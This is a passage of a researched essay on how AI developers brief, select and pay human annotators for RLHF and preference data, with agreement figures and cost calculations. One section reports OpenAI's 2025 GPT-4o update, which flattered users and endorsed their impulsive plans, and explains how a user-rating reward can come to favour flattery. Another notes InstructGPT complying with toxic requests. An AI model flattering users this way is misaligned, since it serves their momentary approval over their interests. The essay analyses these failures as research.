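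An accident in another task shows what annotators might do if they knew more. The researchers were training a model to continue stories in a happy tone, and had told annotators to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. A programming error then reversed the reward, so the model learned to write only explicit text. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. They suggest letting any annotator stop the training, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord. Annotators could tell that something had gone wrong only if they knew what the model was supposed to learn.

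### Closer contact with annotators

Several of the same researchers tried again with longer training and much more contact. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a small group of annotators before writing the instructions. During paid training, new annotators sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements on video calls.

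The researchers deliberately withheld the original post until annotators had written down what they understood from each summary alone. This briefly put annotators in the position of someone who would see only the summary, and the researchers defined quality by how well a summary served that reader. A summary can seem clear to someone who has just read the post but confuse someone who hasn't.

On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The estimate for the whole training set was 73%. These were choices between two summaries, so guessing would give 50%, and the figures can't be set directly beside those from 2019. Correcting both for chance with the formula for kappa, and assuming that guesses are spread evenly, gives a rough comparison:

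2019, annotators with researchers: (0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.17

2020, annotators with researchers: (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

Agreement among the researchers, calculated the same way, hardly changed, going from 0.48 to 0.46. So the task had probably not become much easier, and the annotators seem to have moved toward the researchers' standard. Part of the increase may come from excluding comparisons in which either person had no preference.

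The models also improved. People preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length, and the researchers checked that the models were not simply being rewarded for copying. But the better briefing can't account for all of the improvement. The new models were up to about nine times the size of the old one. The researchers also collected feedback in large batches, which made quality easier to control, and dismissed the weakest annotators. Training also started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues used that starting point, their model copied whole sentences from Reddit posts only 6% of the time, even though the instructions had not changed.

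The closer contact was expensive, because the training set took thousands of hours of annotators' time and a great deal of the researchers' time. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality human summaries, so they could not test whether the money was better spent on comparisons or on examples.

### Annotators who could not see the use

The purpose of customers' requests to OpenAI's general-purpose models was less obvious than that of a summary, and the company's next project had to deal with that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. The researchers kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time.

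In a screening test, the researchers checked how often candidates agreed with the researchers' own labels for sensitive text and rankings of answers, aiming for about 75% agreement on each. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, with a target score of 6 out of 7, and named the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to recognise offensive language. Those who passed received training, detailed instructions and a chat room for questions.

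Annotators chosen through a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore didn't raise agreement, although its main aim was to find people who would notice harmful content. The unscreened group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

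The annotators couldn't see where an answer would appear. Early in the project, the researchers asked them whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the answer. For example, a toxic paragraph does harm when a chatbot sends it to a customer, but it may be useful to someone building a filter for toxic text.

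Because the downstream use was unknown, the researchers asked annotators whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, and added narrower questions, such as whether it contained violence or denigrated a protected group. For borderline cases in the final evaluation, the instructions told annotators to imagine a customer assistant helping them with the task and to choose the answer they would rather receive. Imagining the same situation probably made their answers more consistent, but it would have misled them whenever the real customer was doing something else. The project is good evidence that developers found it hard to get judgments of harm without knowledge of downstream use, but the researchers report no test of whether the substitute questions worked better.

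The researchers told the same annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because they cared most about those two qualities. The trained model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and when asked for toxic text it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. It also hedged too much, sometimes listing several possible answers to a simple question. The researchers suspect that this came from telling annotators to reward humility about what the model knew. Both faults look like effects of the briefing, and annotators who followed it more carefully would have reinforced them.

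### Leaving "helpful" to the crowd

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in the same year, mostly letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The crowdworkers talked to the model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response.

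The researchers selected crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not remove anyone for disagreeing. They later found that crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor. They had hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make the dataset about as useful as a smaller one with more checking. Coyne notes, however, that the company banned a few people for very poor work and discussed hard cases in a shared channel.

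| Project | What annotators received | Annotators with researchers | Annotators with each other | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | A few lines of criteria; examples passed on through a vendor | 38% | 46% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Paid training, reasons for the researchers' choices, regular contact | 73% overall; 77% on one set | 72% | 50% |
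| Ouyang and colleagues | Screening, detailed instructions, a chat room | About 75% as a target in screening | 72.6%; 77.3% without screening | About 50% |
| Bai and colleagues | Freedom to interpret the main terms | About 63% | – | 50% |

The closer briefings increased annotators' agreement with the company. This is clearly useful if annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, as in Stiennon and colleagues' project, whose stated goal was summaries that were good by the researchers' own standards. It is less useful if the designers are wrong or want to learn something from the annotators. Bai and colleagues accepted less agreement in exchange for more variety.

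Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers a loose briefing, but it included one firm instruction, that "lying isn't helpful". They presume that this instruction is why the models became somewhat more honest. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group that worked without the instruction, so they could not confirm it.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a later project, *Safe RLHF* (2023), which changed the question put to crowdworkers. They judged helpfulness and safety separately, and the project then collected judgments on responses from the same round with a single question about overall preference. Agreement among crowdworkers was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, but only 61.7% for overall preference. Crowdworkers also agreed with the researchers more often when the questions were separate. Separate questions meant they didn't have to weigh safety against helpfulness,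 which the developers did later, during training. This supports Coyne's advice to split annotation into dimensions, and it didn't require explaining the product to the crowdworkers.

### Users who know their need

A user who rates a chatbot's answer knows who asked the question, but usually knows little about what the company will do with the rating. The customers whose requests went into InstructGPT's training data saw a recurring notice that their data might train later models, but this didn't give them enough information to understand the effect of any particular response.

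OpenAI had trouble with this kind of feedback in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's post-mortem from that May, describes the evidence the company had before the release.

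The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how that can happen. Suppose the main reward model gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while a model trained on users' ratings gives the candid answer 1 point and the flattering one 2.5. If users' ratings count for a fraction w of the total, the candid answer's lead is

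(1 − w) × (2 − 1) + w × (1 − 2.5) = 1 − 2.5w

The candid answer leads by 0.5 at w = 0.2 but trails by 0.25 at w = 0.5. Training will then favour flattery, even though the main reward model's scores have not changed.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in live tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the new version on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

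The users could tell whether an answer pleased them, and their ratings probably reflected that accurately, but OpenAI needed to know whether the model was good for them. A person who gives a thumbs-up to encouragement for a rash plan has not yet seen how the plan turns out, much like the customers in the simulated shop who rated a chatbot before learning what they had bought.

A post-mortem describes one case in which the testers, who were the better-informed judges, were right to worry. That doesn't show that OpenAI should simply have trusted them, because judging how much weight such worries deserve also requires the cases in which testers felt uneasy and the model was fine. No one tested whether users would have rated differently if they had known that their clicks would shape the model's character.

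### Estimating which users pay attention

A company can't easily check users' ratings with the methods it uses for paid annotators, because it doesn't choose their questions and can't make them answer the same one twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes another check for when a chatbot shows two responses and asks which is better. The company would generate the responses with two models, one known to be stronger. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's response more than half the time, while users who click at random should pick it about half the time.

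They express this as

P(user picks the stronger model) = 0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons and a random clicker in about 25. Someone with an attentiveness of 0.5 will pick it in about 31. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness is distributed among all users, until the estimates settle. The company can then discard the least attentive users' ratings.

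Users' choices alone can't identify both η and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ at 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest first having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate μ.

Cai and Li tested filtering out inattentive users on 400 simulated users, each making 50 comparisons. Attentive choices came from a reward model, and the rest were random. When they removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive, the trained model beat its untrained version more often than without filtering in all four main tests, by 1 to 6 percentage points (for example, 67% instead of 63%). Filtering made no difference when both responses came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

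The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, but real users may not. The main version of the method assumes that μ is the same for everyone. Someone with a good reason to prefer the weaker model, such as wanting shorter answers to read on a phone, would therefore look careless. The filter would then remove the knowledge of personal needs that makes users' ratings valuable. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to reduce this problem. The method also wouldn't have protected OpenAI from sycophancy, because if the stronger model flatters more skilfully, a user who reliably chooses flattery will receive a high score for attentiveness.

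### Removing inconsistent annotators

Filtering doesn't always help with paid annotators either. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding people with low agreement did not improve their reward model, and that it was better to keep even low-confidence judgments. The more recent reanalysis by Ghafouri and colleagues is a reason to check closely what such filters remove. Their 18.6% figure for reversed majority verdicts comes from only one of their two datasets, the ratings of harmful prompts.

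They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if a majority rated it above the midpoint. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% may combine both counts, in which case removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

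They measured each annotator's consistency by dividing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. A low ratio counts as consistent. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so an annotator who gives every privacy question a 70 will look more consistent than one who separates harmless questions from dangerous ones. Such a filter may have removed some of the more discerning annotators.

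A simpler check in the same study avoids this problem. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to people judging on the spot from the wording. They also point out that annotators may not know enough about reactors to assess the danger of technical requests.

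A nuclear engineer would probably have seen that the two requests were alike. A sentence about the purpose of the ratings probably wouldn't have helped a layperson see this, though it might have made them read more slowly. The reanalysis can't test this, because it did not vary what annotators knew. It does show that a safety verdict can depend on which annotators a developer keeps. Annotators' age, education, politics and other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer can't solve the problem by recruiting from a particular group.

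### Specialists, scoring guides and model judges

By 2026, outsiders still had little information about what annotators had been told. Coyne surveyed the main papers that year and found that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how annotators were selected and instructed. The InstructGPT paper is unusually open by this standard because it includes long extracts from its instructions.

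Signs of a move toward specialists are clearer. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had laid off about 500 workers from its annotation team and planned to increase its number of specialist annotators tenfold.

Developers also ask experts to write scoring guides for other people or models to apply. For *HealthBench*, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations. A language model then checks each answer against the criteria for that conversation. When physicians write the criteria, they can take account of who is asking and what could go wrong, and nobody has to explain these considerations to each new annotator. DeepMind used a simpler form of this idea in 2022, when it asked annotators whether answers broke specific rules, such as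 one against giving financial advice.

Models have also taken over much of the judging during training. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on standard tests, or better. In one version, constitutional AI, the designers write principles and a language model judges answers by them. Coyne observes that these principles are usually specific enough to convey some of the designers' preferences, whereas human annotators often get instructions as vague as "avoid harmfulness". Some developers therefore give their models fuller instructions than they gave the annotators they replaced.

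## What annotators and task designers report

Outsiders rarely see a developer's instructions to annotators, but researchers and journalists can interview the annotators themselves. Interviews are good evidence of what annotators know about their work, such as whether anyone explained the product to them, and can suggest why missing information would matter. They can't establish how much the missing information lowers quality, because annotators can't say how many labels a better explanation would have changed.

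### Annotators who knew about cars but not about clients

Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 people who ran annotation projects in several countries, and 12 practitioners who relied on labelled data. Most of the annotators marked objects in images for self-driving cars. All had degrees in engineering or technology, and more than half had seen annotation as a first step toward an engineering job in AI. Employers encouraged this hope, for example by commonly testing applicants' programming, though none of the annotators had to program at work.

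New staff usually had about two weeks of training, mostly on the software and the steps of each task. They heard little about AI, although one remembered a brief introduction to how deep learning works. They still knew roughly what their labels were for, and several were proud of that purpose. One explained that a car would make wrong predictions if the data were wrong. But they had no direct contact with clients, so they could not easily find out why a client wanted a particular label.

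In one case, a client rejected a set of images because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guideline. One annotator objected that the difference was sometimes irrelevant, because a car keeps 30 cm away from any object it detects and so would never reach the grass behind a fence. Others dismissed his objection as laziness.

He may have been wrong, since the client might have wanted the same distinction everywhere so that the model could learn it from as many images as possible. Knowing what the labels were for had led him to ask a sensible question, but nobody answered it. A short reply from the client would have either helped him understand the rule or led the client to drop it.

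Annotators' questions went first to quality checkers and team leads, and reached the client only if neither could answer. Asking also took time that annotators didn't have, because companies set daily image targets, often raised them as soon as most people met them, and did not count corrections to rejected work toward them. Companies measured quality as an accuracy rate, usually about 98% by the time they delivered the data, and an annotator who followed a pointless rule would still score well.

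Annotators and the companies using their labels did share some information. A client adopted one annotator's suggestion to add a magnifying-glass icon to its software. Only one of the twelve practitioners worked for a company that told annotators how much their labels had improved its model. Wang and colleagues recruited most of their annotators from a single industry, so people who label text or medical images may have different experiences.

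### When asking seems risky

For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) read 210 instruction documents written by clients and interviewed 41 workers, so they could compare the instructions with what workers told them. Most of the workers were on three crowdwork platforms in Venezuela, and ten were at an outsourcing company in Argentina. Miceli and Posada also spoke to six managers at companies in Bulgaria, Iraq, Kenya and India, and to eight people who bought such work.

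In some of the instructions, clients threatened to ban workers who gave poor answers and to withhold their pay. Most of the workers had limited English, but two of the three platforms provided instructions only in English. One worker had lost access to his account without explanation. He had not asked why in the platform's official chat channel because, he said, people who asked anything there got banned.

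Platforms also checked workers' answers against each other and treated the most common answer as correct. In private groups, workers shared guides that helped them stay close to the majority. The guides translated and explained the instructions, which could be useful, but they could also raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment.

The Argentine company, which the researchers call Alamo, briefed its workers and gave them managers who could answer questions. Most of its workers said that when they were unsure, they followed the client's interpretation, because the client knew what it was building and how it planned to sell it. This makes sense if annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, but it also means they have to guess what the client has in mind when an instruction is unclear. The workers told the researchers that knowing more about clients and their products would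 help them understand the work and do it better. This is plausible, but annotators can be wrong about what would help, as the professional image annotators were about longer instructions.

One of the Venezuelan platforms did explain how the labels would be used. Its trainers told recruits to think like a machine. They gave the example of a worker who labels a police car as an ordinary car, so that a self-driving car later crashes into it, and said the mistake would be the worker's. The lesson was to follow the labels exactly. The trainers did not invite workers to use their knowledge of the labels' purpose to question a rule.

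Many workers in Venezuela also understand how their work serves AI development. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports this from 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews with workers there, over half of whom had university degrees. Miceli and Posada describe workers as often "kept in the dark", but the information they describe as missing is mainly about clients' plans and particular models. Merely telling such workers that they were training AI would tell many of them what they already knew.

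### People who rate Google's AI

More recent accounts come from people who rate chatbots. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian on raters who work on Google's products for a contractor, GlobalLogic. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees. (Casilli (2025), a researcher quoted in the article, reproduces its text in his post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.) According to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, there were thousands of these raters, and they judged the chatbot Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results.

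The newspaper described these raters as training the AI, but a Google spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* said that their ratings help Google measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Both descriptions could be partly true, since ratings that only measure a system can still influence which version a company releases. A rater who read both would not know whether a score would train the model, influence a release decision or have no further use.

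The rest is mostly individual testimony. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, expected the job to involve writing. In Briefly's *How thousands of overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, a repost of the report, she says she instead rated and moderated AI output, some of it violent or sexually explicit. She says she had no warning and signed no consent forms when she started. Another rater said she was under pressure to work faster on medical topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured someone who had just learned of the diagnosis sitting in a car and searching for the text she was editing.

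This rater understood whom her work might reach. Her account suggests that some raters know well how their work will be used but lack the time to do it properly.

Ten people who agreed to speak to a newspaper can't represent thousands, and raters with complaints were probably more willing to talk. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, lists similar complaints, including unclear evaluation metrics, inadequate training and time pressure. The union campaigns for these workers, so it has an interest in publicising bad conditions. None of these sources compares the ratings of people who had better training or more information with those of people who had less.

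The same conditions may now affect domain experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce behind ChatGPT and Gemini that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Hendrix (2026) interviews Posada about a new book arguing that gig-style terms have spread even to doctors and lawyers. If so, a physician hired to judge medical answers may be no freer to challenge an instruction than a crowdworker.

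Knowing the purpose also doesn't guarantee honest work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that people training OpenAI's models had cheated by using AI. These trainers presumably knew they were training AI.

### Developers who explain the use

Some developers do tell annotators more. Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *The Grind for Good Data*, interviewed 19 machine-learning practitioners in Korean about how they build datasets. One data manager told annotators how models and services would use their labels, and found that this made them more motivated and productive. An engineer thought it very important that people who make data learn how the model works or how developers evaluate it. A doctoral student thought annotators didn't need the technical details but would benefit from knowing the model's inputs, outputs and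 current weaknesses.

Cha and colleagues conclude that understanding the goal can improve annotation quality. The data manager's experience supports only the narrower claim that it can make annotators more motivated and productive. Such annotators are not necessarily more accurate, as Chandler and Kapelner's cell-marking experiment suggested. The data manager was also judging their own practice and had no uninformed group for comparison.

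Another engineer found written guidelines insufficient because they couldn't convey how annotators should think. This engineer showed annotators, for instance in a video recording, how to move their attention through an item while labelling it. Their work became more consistent, and they began to report similar kinds of difficult cases. This would be useful if the engineer looked in the right places, but otherwise all the annotators would overlook the same things.

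### Reasons to say less

Confidentiality is the most obvious reason for withholding information from annotators. An online retailer wanted to train a system to recognise fake identity documents, and Alamo's workers had to photograph their own documents and those of relatives. Some were uneasy, and a manager recalled having to convince them that nobody would use the pictures for a crime. The manager could not reveal too much of the client's idea because the company had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The researcher who visited Alamo also had to sign one, so the published study omits clients' identities and details of their models.

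Explaining things also takes time. Some of the Indian companies skipped training before a project when a client was in a hurry. People who joined halfway through learned by sitting beside someone more experienced.

A third reason is that developers may want reactions they haven't influenced. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, who write tasks and post them on crowdwork platforms. Their tasks involved material such as hate speech or graphic violence, and the interviews were about whether to warn workers of it. Warning workers is different from explaining what the labels are for, but the designers' arguments apply to both.

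Some designers thought warnings protected the data. One had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers adequately, and suspected that unprepared people were avoiding painful memories. Other designers thought warnings would bias the data by leading people to expect harm and look for it. One of them preferred to tell workers that a task collected opinions about a computer system, without mentioning that the researchers were looking for concerns about sensitive topics, which withheld part of the purpose as well as the risk. Another had turned off a platform filter that would have limited the task to people who had agreed to see sensitive material, because the filter seemed to prevent "raw" reactions.

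Two designers also worried that extensive warnings or screening would leave them with too few workers and slow the project down. Losing workers can also change the results, even if a warning doesn't affect anyone's judgment. Suppose 100 workers are asked to rate how upsetting a post is. Eighty would give it 40 points and 20 would give it 90, for an average of 50. If a warning leads those 20 to leave, the average falls to 40, although nobody has changed their mind. A designer who compared only the averages might conclude that the warning had made people less sensitive.

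The designers relied mostly on experience and intuition, and Qian and colleagues did not test which side was right. Both could be right, because a warning may help people describe a traumatic event in detail but spoil a test of what they notice unprompted. If the concern is about explaining the purpose, a developer could collect one judgment before the explanation and another after it. This wouldn't work for warnings about distressing material, which have to come first.

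### Discussing definitions for ten weeks

Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, tried to remove most of the barriers that annotators had described in interviews. They wanted to label 11,973 online comments for six qualities, such as curiosity and moral outrage. They hired annotators in the United States through a staffing agency, explained the project's objectives in individual interviews, and formed two groups of four. (The paper also refers to seven annotators in all.)

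Each group had three 90-minute training sessions with a researcher. Annotators labelled examples on their own, discussed their disagreements, and helped rewrite definitions that were hard to apply. The definitions then stayed fixed. For the rest of the ten-week project, each group met weekly with a researcher to review its agreement scores and discuss difficult comments.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. They compared it with agreement in an older dataset of similar size, whose annotators had followed a template and could not exchange feedback with the task designers.

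| Quality | Older crowdworkers' labels | Labels after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Empathy | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |
| Respect | – | 0.489 |

Agreement was higher for all five qualities the researchers could compare, by an average of 0.248. The difference is large, but the older dataset is not a control group. The new annotators had passed an interview in which they explained their reasoning aloud, they earned at least $15 an hour, and they saw their agreement scores every week. Any of these could have raised agreement without the discussions.

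Clearer definitions could also explain part of it. Before the main project, the researchers ran two pilot studies, each with 40 crowdworkers who did not attend the group meetings. In the first, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities. After the researchers refined the definitions, agreement rose for almost every quality, and the range was 0.12 to 0.43. The groups that met every week reached higher agreement still, but they also differed from the crowdworkers in selection, pay and practice.

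The choice of comments also affects agreement. The researchers noticed that agreement fell when a quality was rare in a batch, and they had used a model to select comments more likely to show the qualities they wanted. If the older dataset contained fewer such comments, its agreement scores would have been lower even with equally good annotators.

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha measures how much annotators agree, not how good their labels are. This matters especially here because many of the comments were political, and none of the annotators who gave their political views placed themselves at the centre or on the right. One annotator said it was very difficult to stay unbiased about far-right politics. People with similar politics might easily agree on which comments express moral outrage and which merely state a fact, and weekly discussions could strengthen that shared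 view instead of correcting it.

The annotators valued the meetings. One said that hearing colleagues' approaches had helped with comments that were hard to label, and another advised leaving the definitions open until after the training week. They were still finding new problems with the definitions several weeks in, which suggests that even a good initial briefing would have missed some. The process was expensive. If all eight people worked their planned 17 hours a week, their basic wages came to at least $20,400, or about $1.70 per comment, excluding bonuses and the researchers' time.

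The meetings could not solve every problem. One annotator said that knowing little about Canadian politics or Catholic teaching had made some comments hard to understand. The researchers excluded comments containing the words "Trudeau" and "Canada" from later batches.

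## The cost in scale and in independence

The ten weeks of discussion cost at least $1.70 per comment, and the same money could have bought extra labels from people who had never attended a meeting. Money spent on informing annotators, or on hiring people who already know the subject, could instead buy more judgments. Either approach can also make annotators' errors more alike, which reduces the benefit of having many annotators.

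### Seven crowdworkers or one expert

Suppose an expert labels items correctly 80% of the time and a crowdworker 65% of the time. If the crowdworkers' errors are independent, the chance that at least four out of seven are right is

35 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35³ + 21 × 0.65⁵ × 0.35² + 7 × 0.65⁶ × 0.35 + 0.65⁷ = 0.80

The four terms are the chances that exactly four, five, six and seven of the seven crowdworkers are right. A majority vote of seven crowdworkers therefore matches the expert, so using the expert saves money only if an expert's label costs less than about seven times as much as a crowdworker's. A majority vote of five crowdworkers is right 76% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 83% of the time.

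The actual pay ratio is close to that. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide from a company that recruits people to train AI, puts hourly pay in early 2026 at $12 to $25 for beginners, $25 to $53 for people with some experience, and $75 to more than $200 for specialists. The midpoint of the specialist range is about 7.4 times that of the beginner range, but the ratio between a particular specialist and a particular beginner could be 3 or 16. The figures are estimates from job listings, some of them Mercor's own, and they don't include what a recruiter adds to the developer's bill.

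The price of a label also depends on how long it takes. Annotators in Markiewicz's study needed about six minutes to check a dialogue for social influence. At Mercor's rates, that would cost $1.20 to $2.50 from a beginner and $7.50 to $20 from a specialist. Finding specialists takes time too. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research group, every Mercor candidate completes a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent. The interview helps select people but doesn't brief them on a project.

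A developer could instead brief the crowdworkers. A half-hour briefing at $18.50 an hour, the middle of the beginner range, costs $9.25 per person. If it raises each person's accuracy from 65% to 70%, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time, which is better than a vote of seven without the briefing. The developer then needs two fewer labels per item and recovers the cost of the briefing once each person has labelled about 75 items that take a minute each, or 13 that take six minutes.

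The five-point gain is an assumption, and Chandler and Kapelner's results suggest that explaining the purpose alone might achieve much less. The calculation also shows that briefing makes more sense for annotators who do more work. Crowdworkers who label four images and leave, as in the study of surgical instruments, do far too little to justify half an hour of instruction. A developer who wants informed annotators therefore has a financial reason to keep a small team for a long time.

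### When adding people stops helping

Now suppose that the crowdworkers lack the same piece of context for 20 out of every 100 items and all misread those items in the same way. For example, they might not have seen a file that says the baby with the fever is six weeks old. If their average accuracy is still 65%, they must be right about 81% of the time on the other 80 items. A majority vote of seven crowdworkers would then be right on 78 of the 100 items. A majority vote of a hundred would be right on 80, and adding more people would not help, because they would all make the same 20 mistakes.

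The table compares ways to spend money in this situation. It assumes that a label takes one minute, that pay is at the middle of Mercor's ranges, and that experts are right 80% of the time on every kind of item.

| Who judges each of 100 items | Labels | Wages | Correct items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven crowdworkers | 700 | $216 | 78 |
| A hundred crowdworkers | 10,000 | $3,083 | 80 |
| One expert | 100 | $229 | 80 |
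| An expert for the 20 misread items, three crowdworkers for the rest | 260 | $120 | 89 |
| Three crowdworkers who have the missing context | 300 | $93 | 91 |

The last row assumes that the context completely removes the shared mistake. Even if reading the context doubled the time per label, adding it would cost less than hiring an expert for every item. But this works only when a developer can attach the missing information, such as the baby's age. If the crowdworkers don't know why the age matters, they also need a rule that explains it, or the developer needs an expert.

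### Mixing experts, crowdworkers and models

To save expert time by sending experts only the difficult items, a developer has to find those items first. Disagreement among crowdworkers is the obvious sign of difficulty, but it misses the 20 items in the example, on which the crowdworkers agree and are wrong. A developer should therefore also send experts a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed.

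*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) proposes a more active search that trains language models to look for comparisons in which a reward model reverses a clear human preference. People haven't yet judged the newly generated comparisons, so the search can only produce candidates for them to check. The choice of people still matters, because if a reward model learned from crowdworkers to overlook the danger to young babies, more crowdworkers might confirm its mistake.

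A developer can also keep all the crowdworkers but trust some more than others. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model and estimate each annotator's reliability at the same time. For a task with K possible labels, they assume that

P(annotator gives label y) = β × P(model gives label y) + (1 − β) / K

where β is the annotator's reliability, from 0 to 1. Suppose there are three labels and the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9. An annotator with a β of 0.8 should say "toxic" about 79% of the time, and one with a β of 0.1 about 39% of the time. Training looks for the model and the values of β that make the recorded labels most likely. Someone whose labels look like guesses gets a low β and has little influence on the model. The method needs no answer key, and it works even when each item has only one label and there is no majority to take.

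The researchers tested the method on online comments and film reviews that real crowdworkers had labelled. It was more accurate than the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. With one label per comment, it raised accuracy at spotting personal attacks from 84.7% to 92.4%, compared with 96.3% for a model trained on the answer key. These gains are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary project, because the researchers kept only the workers who agreed most and least with the answer key. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, the method made no real difference.

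Preference comparisons for chatbots usually have two options, and the method estimates reliability poorly from so few. In one simulation, it gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time a β of only 0.28, although the trained model still improved. The method also can't correct a misreading that everyone shares. The simulations didn't test for one, because the annotators' mistakes fell on items at random rather than on items that misled them all. If nine annotators miss the danger to a young baby and a paediatrician sees it, the model may learn to predict the nine and treat the paediatrician as unreliable. Estimating each person's reliability separately for each task could reduce this problem, provided that the paediatrician is right on most of the medical items and the developer can find that out.

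A model judge can score many conversations for very little money, and it can read the whole conversation and a physician's scoring guide each time. But if it misunderstands the guide, it will misunderstand it in every conversation, so a hundred judgments from one model are much less independent than judgments from a hundred people.

Having people check the model's verdicts helps less than it might seem. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, reports that people are more likely to confirm a machine's plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it. A developer can reduce this tendency by recording the person's judgment before showing them the model's. That takes as much human time as ordinary annotation, so it makes sense for a sample of the items rather than all of them.

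### How many judgments a hundred people give

Errors don't have to be identical to be costly. If annotators' errors are equally large on average and any two people's errors have a correlation of c, the average of n ratings is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

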